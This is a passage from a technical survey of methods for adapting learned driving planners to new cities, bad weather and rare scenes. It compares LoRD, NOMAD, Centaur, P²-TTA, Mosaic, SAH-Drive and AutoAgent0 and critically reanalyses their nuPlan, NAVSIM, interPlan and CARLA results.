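For the nuPlan test, Diehl and colleagues trained DTPP on about 155,000 samples from Boston and Pittsburgh and fine-tuned it on about 33,000 from Singapore. They then ran 80 closed-loop scenarios from the original cities and 80 from Singapore. They also trained some versions with rewards for progress and avoiding collisions, and with the car's past movement randomly hidden.

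In the table, "error" is the average distance in metres from the human path over eight seconds, and closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100. The old-city figures are calculated from the paper's results for Singapore and for the average of old and new cities.

| Planner | Singapore: error | Non-reactive | Reactive | Old cities: error | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.32 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 2.78 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
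| Fine-tuning | 2.53 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 2.97 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRD | 2.42 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 2.86 | 55.7 | 68.8 |
| LoRD, mixed data | 2.37 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 2.57 | 71.8 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning, extra rewards | 2.54 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 2.88 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| LoRD, extra rewards | 2.54 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 2.86 | 69.7 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning on Singapore data brought the planned paths in Singapore about 0.8 metres closer to the human ones, but the planner drove worse there. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a different planner and found in open-loop tests that the benefit carried over almost fully among the three American cities but only partly to Singapore, where people drive on the left.

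The Singapore recordings contain fewer vehicles, larger gaps and lower speeds, and Diehl and colleagues suspect that this makes them too easy. On a mostly empty road, the car's recent movement predicts its next movement well, so the planner can learn to rely on it and ignore other traffic. In one closed-loop example, the fine-tuned planner overestimates the speed of the car ahead and runs into it, while the version with LoRD and the extra rewards brakes in time. Hiding the car's past movement during training removes this shortcut, and the collision reward penalises paths that ignore traffic.

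With these changes, LoRD had the best driving scores in Singapore. The paper's abstract reports a 9.93% improvement over standard fine-tuning. The paper attributes this gain to non-reactive traffic, but it matches the rise from 69.5 to 76.4 in reactive traffic. The 9.93% also comes from comparing a planner trained with extra rewards to one trained without them. When both have the rewards, the gain is about 9% in reactive traffic and 8% in non-reactive traffic.

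The more practical comparison is with the unchanged planner, where the gains are 1.9 points in non-reactive traffic and 5.9 in reactive traffic. With 80 scenarios, turning one complete failure into a perfect drive raises the average by 1.25 points. The table has no error ranges, so the smaller gain could easily be luck.

A low path error can be misleading. Diehl and colleagues also fine-tuned a simpler network that outputs a path directly, without computing costs. Its path error in Singapore was 1.47 metres, far lower than that of any version of DTPP, but it scored only 19.4 in non-reactive closed loop.

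### What the planner forgets

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the non-reactive score in Boston and Pittsburgh from 77.6 to 55.5. With the best LoRD version, the score fell only to 69.7, but the planner still lost more in those cities (7.9 points in non-reactive traffic and 10.5 in reactive traffic) than it gained in Singapore. Mixing in old data helped in non-reactive traffic but hurt in reactive traffic. Diehl and colleagues report no nuPlan run that combines mixed data with the extra rewards, though that would be the natural way to try to get the benefits of both.

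The evidence for their remedies is stronger on exiD, a dataset of German motorway driving, where they averaged results over three training runs. The base model trained on six locations, then adapted to a seventh, and predicted the movements of several vehicles together in open loop. On the original six locations, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average error in the vehicles' final positions from 1.95 to 2.90 metres. With mixed old and new data, the error was 2.22 metres, and adding LoRD brought it back to 1.95. The 23.33% reduction in forgetting reported in the abstract comes from this dataset. Mixing worked best with a quarter as much old data as new.

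Forgetting matters less for a change of city than for a change of weather. A company knows which city each car is in, so it can load one version of the planner in Singapore and another in Boston. Choosing a version is harder when a scene is unfamiliar in a way nobody anticipated.

Fine-tuning also needs human paths to copy, though perhaps fewer than engineers assume. *RoCA* adapts a planner to a new city without using recorded human paths. On nuScenes scenes with turns, the SparseDrive planner had an average path error of 1.06 metres when it was moved from Boston to Singapore. The error fell to 0.79 metres after fine-tuning on human paths and to 0.80 after adaptation without them. These are open-loop results, so the driving itself might not have improved.

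### Practising on the new city's map

The method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* is called NOMAD, and it replaces human recordings with practice. It needs a lane-level map of the new city, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Adaptation works as follows:

1. Train a planner by imitation in the old city.
2. Place vehicles at random on the new city's lanes, with plausible speeds, and give each one a goal further along the road.
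3. Let copies of the planner drive all the vehicles in a simulator.
4. Reward each vehicle with 1 point for reaching its goal, and subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
5. Adjust the planner to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting away from how it drove in the old city.

This kind of training is called self-play. The penalty in step 5 is 0.08 times the average, over the steps of a drive, of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

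KL = Σ p_old(a) · ln(p_old(a) / p_new(a))

Here p_old(a) and p_new(a) are the probabilities that the old and new planners give to an action a. The penalty is largest when the new planner rarely takes an action that the old one often took. If the old planner chose two actions equally often and the new one chooses the first 99% of the time, KL is 1.61. If the old planner chose the first action 99% of the time and the new one chooses both equally often, KL is only 0.64. Without the penalty, a planner trained on such a simple reward might reach its goals by driving in ways no human would.

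Self-play also deals with compounding error, because the planner has to continue from its own mistakes on the new city's roads. This is similar to DAgger, but with a reward in place of the expert.

Training used 25,600 generated scenes and took 72 hours on a powerful graphics card. The tests used 800 recorded nuPlan scenarios of nine seconds each. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within two metres of its goal in time. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed, by cause.

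| Transfer | Planner | Failed | Left the road | Collision only | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | before adaptation | 57.7 | 36.0 | 1.2 | 20.5 |
| | NOMAD | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Singapore to Boston | before adaptation | 63.3 | 26.9 | 3.1 | 33.3 |
| | NOMAD | 13.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 9.7 |

These are the largest closed-loop gains of any adaptation method here, and they occur in both directions. The planner mostly learned to stay on the road. In one Boston scene, the planner trained in Singapore keeps to the left and meets another vehicle head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four vehicles collide and none reaches its goal. After adaptation, all four keep right and reach their goals.

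The starting point was weak, however. The imitation planner trained in Boston succeeded in only 42% of attempts in Singapore, and even one trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios succeeded in only 55%. Part of the improvement must therefore come from practice in general. When the planner practised only in Boston and was then tested in Singapore, it did better than without practice but levelled off well below NOMAD, so the new city's map clearly helped. Adding 3,200 scenarios of human driving from Singapore to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

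The success rate is also more lenient than the one in CARNOVEL. It counts arrivals, and vehicles in this simulator can continue after a collision, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal counts as a success. In the main test, copies of the same planner drove every moving vehicle, which made the traffic unusually predictable for them. The practice scenes and test scenarios share a road network, since all of nuPlan's Singapore data comes from one district. The claim that NOMAD uses no driving data from the new city needs a small qualification, because the researchers estimated traffic density and speed limits from nuPlan recordings of that city. Traffic sensors and road signs could supply the same figures.

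They acknowledge that parking areas missing from the map and local driving customs remain difficult, and that simulated vehicles move exactly as commanded. The results above are all from the new city, so they don't show how much the planner forgot about the old one.

### Updating the planner while it drives

LoRD and NOMAD both finish changing the planner before the car enters service. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) updates the planner before every decision, using only what the car has just seen. This is called test-time training. There is no recorded human path to learn from, so the update is meant to make the planner less uncertain.

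Centaur builds on Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores a fixed list of 8,192 paths and drives the one with the highest score. Many of these paths are nearly identical, so the spread of scores over the full list says little about whether the planner is undecided. Centaur measures uncertainty over directions instead:

1. Sample 100 paths from the list, favouring those that scored well on average in training.
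2. Pick five of them as reference paths: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign each of the 100 paths to the nearest reference path.
4. Add up the scores in each of the five groups and divide by the total, which gives five shares p that add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p · ln p.

Sima and colleagues call H the cluster entropy. It is 0 if one direction has the entire score and ln 5 (about 1.61) if all five directions have equal shares. The shares below are invented percentages.

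| Scene | Sharp left | Slight left | Forward | Slight right | Sharp right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 2 | 94 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Torn | 1 | 48 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |

In the scene where the planner is split between two directions, those two contribute 0.35 each (0.48 · 0.73) and the other three contribute 0.17 together, for a total of about 0.87. Sima and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a sign of possible failure.

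To update the planner, Centaur calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the entropy in each of the last four frames, and averages the results. It then adjusts the parameters once, in the direction that lowers the entropy. The update changes only the part of the network that scores paths.

### Does lower entropy mean a better plan?

The entropy doesn't measure safety. If slight left led forward by 50% to 46%, lowering the entropy would tend to widen that lead, even if the left path ran into oncoming traffic. The entropy also doesn't account for whether all five directions score well or badly. REDOUBT's confidence term avoids this weakness.

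Lowering the entropy can still help because Hydra-MDP chooses a single path, which may be an outlier. In a roundabout scene, the highest-scoring path veers slightly left, against the traffic, while its neighbours score poorly. The group of paths to the slight right has a higher total score, and after the update the planner goes right. Centaur thus works somewhat like a vote among similar paths from one model, whereas RIP combines several models' ratings of one path. Centaur fails when the planner is confident and wrong. Sima and colleagues show a case where the update raised the scores of two better paths, but not enough to change the choice.

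They tested Centaur on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. The planner receives 1.5 seconds of camera images and laser scans and produces one four-second path. A simulator follows this path to the end while the other vehicles move as recorded. The score is:

no collision · on the road · (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

The planner plans only once, so this is still an open-loop test, although a more informative one than the distance to a human path.

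| Planner | Score | No collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 90.3 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 86.5 |
| With a cautious fallback | 64.2 | 99.7 | – | 8.2 |
| Updated with a different grouping | 91.8 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 85.7 |
| Centaur | 92.6 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 85.9 |
| Recorded human path | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

Centaur closed about half the gap between Hydra-MDP and the human driver. Most of this gain doesn't depend on grouping paths by direction, because a version that groups them by their predicted scores reached 91.8. On the public leaderboard, the two versions scored 92.1 ± 0.3 and 91.9 ± 0.2 over three training runs, a difference too small to show which is better.

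The fallback in the second row replaces the plan with a cautious path whenever the entropy exceeds 0.8. Sima and colleagues use its poor result to argue against fallbacks, but their figures are inconsistent. Their detection results imply that the threshold flags about 30% of frames. Even if the car had made no progress in those frames, average progress would have stayed above 55, but it is 8.2 in the table. The fallback seems to have replaced the plan in nearly every frame.

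The entropy is a weak alarm. It exceeded 0.8 in 62.8% of the frames where the planner failed, and the alarm classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Never raising an alarm would have been correct for 84.4% of frames, because the planner failed in only 15.6%. In 1,000 frames, the alarm would catch 98 of 156 failures and raise 206 false alarms. The definition of failure is also unclear. Sima and colleagues define it as a score of zero, but if 15.6% of frames scored zero, the average score could be at most 84.4, and Hydra-MDP's is 90.3.

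NAVSIM draws its training and test frames from the same nuPlan cities, so the gain isn't evidence about unfamiliar scenes. Sima and colleagues also built a harder test, navsafe, from 229 of the frames, including roundabouts, bad weather and car parks. The score there rose from 56.5 to 74.1, against 94.7 for the human driver. Roundabouts improved from 32.6 to 76.5, but yielding, for example to pedestrians, fell from 71.6 to 59.3. These two categories have only 7 and 11 frames. The researchers found the hard frames by sorting the test set by the scores of a strong planner, which they named as Hydra-MDP, so almost any altered version of Hydra-MDP would probably improve on it somewhat.

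### Bad weather and faulty sensors

Dense fog can make a camera image unfamiliar even on a familiar road. P²-TTA, the method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, uses two signals to adapt to such conditions.

One is the uncertainty of the planner's object detections, measured as the entropy of each detection. A detection with 50% confidence has an entropy of 0.69, while one with either 95% or 5% confidence has 0.20. Lowering the entropy could therefore make the planner dismiss a pedestrian it had detected with 40% confidence, when it would be safer to look again.

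The other signal is the error in the planner's last prediction. At each frame, P²-TTA runs the planner again on the previous frame and measures the squared distance between the position it predicted for the present and the car's actual position. If an update doesn't reduce this distance, the method reverses it. P²-TTA also limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average. It changes about 0.01% of the planner's parameters, based on the paper's parameter counts, though the paper reports 0.11%. An update takes 20 milliseconds on average.

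The researchers added artificial noise, fog, snow and brightness changes to nuScenes images, at the strongest of five levels. In a separate test, they combined motion blur with position errors of about a metre and heading errors of about two degrees. Recovery is the share of lost performance that adaptation restored. For example, noise raised the collision rate of the UniAD planner from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%, a recovery of 35%. The last two columns are averages over six planners.

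| Condition | UniAD collisions before (%) | After (%) | Path error recovered | Collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.95 | 0.72 | 36% | 30% |
| Fog | 0.32 | 0.31 | 58% | 23% |
| Snow | 0.97 | 0.84 | 26% | 20% |
| Brightness | 0.33 | 0.32 | 25% | 32% |
| Position, heading and blur | 1.30 | 0.32 | 22% | 30% |

Adaptation helped in every condition but recovered less than half of the lost performance. The averages can exaggerate the benefit. Under noise, one planner had a path recovery of 95% because its error had risen by only two centimetres. Without that planner, the average recovery falls from 36% to 25%.

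Greater confidence in the detections was not enough to fix the plan. In a test on UniAD under noise, the detection signal alone recovered 19% of the collisions but only 1% of the path error. The position signal alone recovered 20% of the path error but slightly increased collisions. Using both recovered 35% of the collisions and 30% of the path error. With position errors of two metres or more, the path recovery fell to about zero because the measured position was no longer a reliable check.

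The Boston-trained SparseDrive planner also adapted in Singapore, without artificial weather. Its collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North, from 0.10% to 0.06% in Queenstown and from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village. All three rates remained well above the 0.01% it had in Boston.

All these figures come from open-loop tests, which have an extra limitation here. The recorded car follows a human driver, so the "actual position" is where the human drove, and every update contains a small piece of expert demonstration. A car that carried out its own plans would end up roughly where it had predicted, even if the plan was bad, so the position signal would provide much less correction.

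A small closed-loop test avoids this problem. The researchers ran five planners on ten CARLA routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, with strong noise in the images. The average driving score was 71 without noise, 50 with it and 56 after adaptation. Adaptation improved all five planners' scores, but two planners still collided on as many routes as before. When the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the highest-scoring one, which favours adaptation. With only ten routes, each route changes a success rate by 10 points.

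### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Planner changes | Closed-loop evidence in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | human driving recorded in the new city | before deployment | 80 scenarios, gains of 2 to 6 points |
| NOMAD | map, speed limits, traffic density, simulator | before deployment | 800 scenarios, failures down from 58% to 8% |
| Centaur | the last four frames | before every decision | none |
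| P²-TTA | recent frames and the car's measured position | at every frame | 10 routes, average gain of 6 points |

The methods that need the least preparation also have the weakest evidence. Of the four, only these could respond to a sudden storm or a road missing from the map, but nobody can check the updated planner before it drives. Engineers can first test a planner adapted with LoRD or NOMAD in simulation and reject it if it performs worse than before.

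None of the four methods has to detect an unfamiliar scene. With LoRD and NOMAD, the engineers know that the city is new. Centaur and P²-TTA update the planner all the time, including in familiar scenes, where this seems to do little harm. On clean images, P²-TTA reduced the collision rate by an average of 3.4%. Sima and colleagues also tried updating Centaur only when the uncertainty was high, using the version that groups paths by score. The benchmark score was 91.3 instead of 91.8, and the average computing time fell from 313 to 280 milliseconds per decision, compared with 244 for Hydra-MDP alone. Updating without a detector therefore takes more computing time but does not seem to reduce quality. The P²-TTA paper leaves the question of when to start and stop adapting to future work.

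## Mosaic: checking the plan instead of the scene

Unlike LoRD, NOMAD and Centaur, which change the planner, *Mosaic* leaves its planners unchanged and checks each path just before the car would drive it. A learned planner and a rule-based planner each propose a path, a verifier rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision, and an arbitrator picks the better of those that remain. If neither path passes, the car makes an emergency stop. Mosaic does not compute a novelty score for the scene. On a benchmark of deliberately rare scenes, it scored 54 out of 100, ten points more than the better of its two planners. SAH-Drive, which hands such scenes to a learned planner, scored 64.

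### How Mosaic chooses a path

Mosaic's rule-based planner is PDM-Closed. Its learned planner is FlowDrive*, a flow-matching model trained on nuPlan. The asterisk marks a version that also selects among its paths in a hand-written final step, so it isn't purely learned. Each planning step works as follows:

1. Both planners propose a path.
2. The verifier assumes that every other road user keeps its present velocity. It rejects a path if the car would cause a collision within two seconds.
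3. If both paths pass, the arbitrator scores them and takes the higher one. In a tie, it takes FlowDrive*'s path.
4. If one path passes, the car follows it.
5. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². Nothing checks this last manoeuvre.

The arbitrator's score resembles nuPlan's, but it gives partial credit in places where nuPlan has only pass or fail. Each part lies between 0 and 1, and the direction factor can only be 0, 0.5 or 1:

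score = collision · road · direction · movement · (7 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort) / 14

The movement factor falls below 1 if the path covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the car's current speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a van blocks the lane. One path stops behind it and scores perfectly on time to collision and comfort, but its progress is 0.05 and its movement factor is 0.25, so its total score is 0.17. The other path moves into the oncoming lane, which halves its direction factor. It scores 0.8 on time to collision, 0.9 on progress and perfectly on comfort, and wins with a total of 0.43.

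The verifier checks only for collisions, so a path with a tenth of its positions off the road would pass. It would lose only a tenth of its score, whereas such a drive would normally score zero in nuPlan.

Both planners came with a similar collision check, which worked only below 18 km/h and braked at about 4 m/s². Mosaic replaces it with one check for all speeds and doubles the braking, which matters at higher speeds. If a stationary obstacle is two seconds away, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a can stop in time only if its stopping distance, v²/2a, is at most 2v, so v can be at most 4a. That limit is 58 km/h at 4 m/s² and 115 km/h at 8 m/s². A wet road may not give the tyres enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², and nuPlan has no heavy rain to test this.

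Mosaic needs no novelty score because its verifier evaluates what would happen if the car followed a path. Positions and velocities are enough to compute a collision, so the check works the same way whether or not the training data contained anything similar. The models in robust imitative planning all learned from the same recordings, whereas PDM-Closed learned from none and can disagree with FlowDrive* for reasons unrelated to the data. RuleFuser also combines rules with imitation, but it weights them by an estimate of the training evidence, so it depends on that estimate being accurate.

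### What the verifier and the second planner add

*Mosaic* separates these contributions on the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used, in reactive traffic.

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the new verifier | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
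| FlowDrive* with the new verifier | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The verifier and the harder brake account for the drop in collisions, and they help a single planner as much as they help the pair. The second planner reduces the other failures, probably cases where one planner gets stuck or leaves the road. Mosaic still scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better of its two planners in 4 of the 14 scenario types.

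PDM-Closed's path scored higher in 28.8% of planning steps and FlowDrive*'s in 18.6%. The other 52.6% were ties, which went to FlowDrive*, so the learned planner drove about 71% of the time. The car made an emergency stop only when the verifier rejected both paths, which happened in 0.12% of steps (197 of 166,806). These shares come from ordinary scenes, and emergency stops may be much more common in rare ones.

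The Mosaic paper classifies ten of the 16 remaining collisions as unavoidable for any planner, because the simulation started in or just before a crash or because objects appeared and vanished in the recording. It attributes two to the way nuPlan assigns fault, and four to noisy perception or the constant-velocity forecast. Ordinary nuPlan scenes therefore leave little room to show further improvement.

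### interPlan: rare scenes made from ordinary ones

In *Mosaic*'s comparison, planners that do well on ordinary nuPlan scenes do far worse on interPlan. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced this benchmark in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*. They first searched nuPlan for hard scenes and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. But 20 of these were simulation faults, 8 involved unrealistic traffic, and 13 were basic planner errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. None required an interactive lane change.

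interPlan has 80 scenes, made by adding objects and road users to real nuPlan scenes or by moving the destination. There are ten scenes of each of eight types: a construction zone, a crash site, a pedestrian who steps out as the car approaches, a parked vehicle to edge around, one to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. A planner scores zero if it gets stuck behind an obstacle. No planner trains on these scenes.

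| Planner | Ordinary scenes, non-reactive | Ordinary scenes, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive* (learned, with rules) | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The fall is largest when measured from the non-reactive scores, from 89.87 to 24.71 for Diffusion Planner and from 92.84 to 41.23 for PDM-Closed. The reactive scores are the fairer baseline because interPlan's traffic also reacts. Against that baseline, Diffusion Planner loses 58 points and PDM-Closed loses 51.

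PDM-Closed has no training data, so a mismatch with training data can't explain its fall. The scenes are harder, and some need manoeuvres that its designers left out. Much of Diffusion Planner's fall may have the same cause. interPlan therefore tests whether a planner can handle rare situations, not how much its performance drops when a scene differs from its training data.

Some of the points are also easier to earn than they look. PDM-Closed can't change lanes and never reached the goal lane in the 30 lane-change scenes, yet Hallgarten and colleagues gave it 62 in each of the three types of lane-change scene because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. These scenes account for more than half of its total score.

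### SAH-Drive: giving rare scenes to the learned planner

Mosaic compares its two planners on equal terms at every step. *SAH-Drive* (2025) starts from a division of labour, with rules for ordinary driving and a learned planner for rare situations. It too pairs PDM-Closed with a model trained on nuPlan, and it decides between them without a novelty score. Both planners' best paths get a score based on collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria, and these scores determine which planner drives:

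- If one planner's path scores poorly, the other planner drives.
- If both score poorly, the learned planner drives and keeps looking for a way through.
- If both are acceptable, a running record of their past scores decides.
- After several excellent scores in a row, PDM-Closed takes over again.

The learned planner drove 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43.3% of the time in one overtaking scene. The switch seems to work as intended, though two scenes are only an illustration.

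The table gives interPlan scores by scene type. The PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* columns come from *Mosaic*'s breakdown, in which both planners seem to use the new verifier.

| Scene type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* | Mosaic | SAH-Drive | SAH-Drive, learned planner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 | 79 |
| Crash site | 0 | 0 | 30 | 44 | 44 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 54 | 78 | 86 | 47 | 44 |
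| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 79 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 27 | 27 | 78 | 74 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 68 | 65 | 64 | 59 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 41 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | 62 | 39 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| All 80 scenes | 43 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 62 |

Over half of Mosaic's gain over FlowDrive* comes from lane changes in medium and dense traffic, where its scores almost match PDM-Closed's. It may have earned them the same way, by staying safely in the wrong lane. Mosaic's result at crash sites is more impressive. Each planner scores zero there on its own, but Mosaic averages 30, so it must have got past in at least three of the ten scenes. Perhaps one planner began the manoeuvre and the other finished it. Mosaic gained nothing at construction zones. PDM-Closed can shift only a metre to either side of its lane, and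 the verifier can't create a way round the cones if neither planner proposes one.

SAH-Drive did much better there and when overtaking. Over all the scenes, its learned planner alone scored 62 and its rules alone scored 40. Switching between them scored just two points more than the learned planner alone. Other learned planners did badly on interPlan, so this result may not support giving rare scenes to learned planners in general. In *SAH-Drive*'s comparison, PlanTF scored 33, GameFormer 11 and Urban Driver 4.

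The difference probably lies in what SAH-Drive's model does. It generates human-like paths without any information about the scene, which is meant to make the paths more varied. This also means an unfamiliar scene can't mislead the model. The system then simulates each path, scores it with hand-written rules, and blends the best one with PDM-Closed's best path. If this explanation is right, SAH-Drive's result supports giving the rules more paths to choose from. Similarly, a fixed list of 64 paths held back robust imitative planning on unfamiliar roads.

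Because SAH-Drive drives boldly, it scores only 47 when a pedestrian steps out, while Mosaic scores 86. Mosaic does better there because it checks for collisions at any speed and brakes hard. On ordinary nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, SAH-Drive scores 90, two points below PDM-Closed alone. It can also take about a second to plan a single frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

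### How far to trust the rules

Mosaic, SAH-Drive and interPlan all rely on traffic that follows simple formulas. The ranking of planners changed with the learned model of other drivers that Peng and colleagues built. The hard scenes in the table come from a set that other researchers selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, formula traffic | Ordinary scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, formula traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
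|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Both rule-based planners lost points, and most learned ones gained. PDM-Closed still led in ordinary scenes but fell behind Diffusion Planner and PlanTF in hard ones. The recorded human path gained 17 to 18 points, which suggests that the new traffic is more realistic. The new traffic may also favour planners that imitate human driving. Only the vehicles that interact most with the car follow the learned model, while the rest replay their recorded movements, and both suit a planner that drives as the recorded human did. IDM planners had a similar advantage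 in formula traffic. The results still suggest that PDM-Closed would contribute less to Mosaic in real traffic than it does on nuPlan.

A planner in a real car also has to work from imperfect perception. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built 16 rule-based planners from textbook methods, each combining one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the speed along it. Each replaced the planner in UniAD, a network that detects objects, predicts their movement and plans a path from camera images, and worked from the output of the rest of the network. He tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars. No planner had a detailed map.

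Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, a gain about seven times its standard error. This planner searches for a path that a car can physically follow, then optimises the steering and speed. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of those the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception. A learned planner can evidently hit an obstacle even when its perception is good enough to avoid it. In 131 other runs both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused the collisions.

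The benefit depended on whether the predictions were right. Textbook planning gained 18.8 points with stationary cars and 17.8 with oncoming ones, but lost 1.0 with cars that steered at the planner's car, because UniAD didn't predict the turn. HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which surely helps a planner that goes around obstacles. Seven of the 16 textbook planners did worse than UniAD's planner, so being rule-based is little indication of a planner's quality.

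### When the verifier has the wrong picture

The main weakness of Mosaic's approach is that the verifier relies on a list of objects and a forecast of their movement, and either can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes. Mosaic's tests barely cover this problem because nuPlan supplies the objects. If a detector misses an overturned lorry, the verifier will approve a path straight through it. A second planner doesn't help, because both proposals go through the same check, and the emergency stop depends on that check too.

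The forecast can fail even when detection works. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has zero velocity, so the verifier predicts that she will stay there and does not reject the plan until she moves. A false detection stops the car for no reason.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tries to correct the picture before the check. It wraps an existing planner in three additional parts:

1. A second detector compares camera images with laser scans to find missed or imaginary objects. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, judges whether the relevant objects make sense.
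2. A rule-based verifier scores each proposed path against the corrected scene.
3. If no path passes, the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, going around or reversing. The system generates paths for it, and the verifier's reasons for rejecting them guide the next attempt. After three failed calls to the model, the car brakes.

The main tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with ordinary routes and altered versions of them. The table shows the effect of adding each part to the camera-based planner SparseDriveV2, averaged over both kinds of route.

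| Version | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| + verifier | 69.1 | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| + corrected scene | 76.0 | 74.0 | 0.050 |
| + recovery manoeuvres | 80.0 | 83.4 | 0.145 |
| Same, but with true object positions | 81.4 | 90.3 | 0.110 |

The verifier alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because it could only brake. Correcting the scene raised the success rate by 14 points, so errors in the perceived scene caused many of the verifier's failures. Recovery manoeuvres added another nine points but almost tripled the collisions, since a car that tries to get past an obstacle sometimes hits it. Even with perfect knowledge of every object's position, almost one route in ten failed.

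The SparseDriveV2 results overstate AutoAgent0's benefit, because AutoAgent0 adds a laser scanner and a detector that the planner lacks. The detector comes from another planner, BridgeDrive, which succeeded on 85.0% of the routes by itself, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0. Adding AutoAgent0 to BridgeDrive is the fairer test. This raised BridgeDrive's success rate from 75.0% to 85.3% on the altered routes and barely changed it on the ordinary ones (95.0% to 95.3%). The researchers had also trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark, which may account for some of the gain.

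*AutoAgent0* also directly compares its method with braking on uncertainty. On 160 of the routes, SparseDriveV2 succeeded 63.8% of the time. Adding a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's scores for its candidate paths indicated uncertainty lowered the success rate to 46.3% overall, and from 52.5% to 32.5% on the altered routes. AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83.8% of all 160 routes. In one scene, the monitor's warning was too brief to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian. In the same scene, AutoAgent0 rejected the path and stopped the car.

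Hallgarten and colleagues had already tested language models for choosing manoeuvres on interPlan. Once a second, the model picked a behaviour, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed planned the path. A small model raised PDM-Closed's score from 42 to 53, almost matching Mosaic, but a larger one reached only 48 and GPT-3.5 only 40. The models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck.

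Newer models do better but are slow. Requests to Claude Opus 5, the model used in AutoAgent0's main tests, took a median of 4.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time. In a sudden emergency, the car has to rely on the detector, the verifier and the brakes, and the model can help only once the car is moving slowly or has stopped.

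## Fail2Drive: what learned planners do when the scene changes

RuleFuser, Mosaic and AutoAgent0 add rules or checks to a learned planner. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the benchmark used in AutoAgent0's main tests, measures how learned planners perform without these additions when one thing in a familiar scene changes. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven planners on 100 familiar routes and on an altered version of each route. Success rates fell by 22.8% on average. One planner that knew the true position of every object still failed often, so poor perception can't explain the whole fall.

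### One difference per pair

All routes are in CARLA's Town13. The two routes in each pair are identical except for one change. The altered routes use 17 new scenario types, which fall into four groups.

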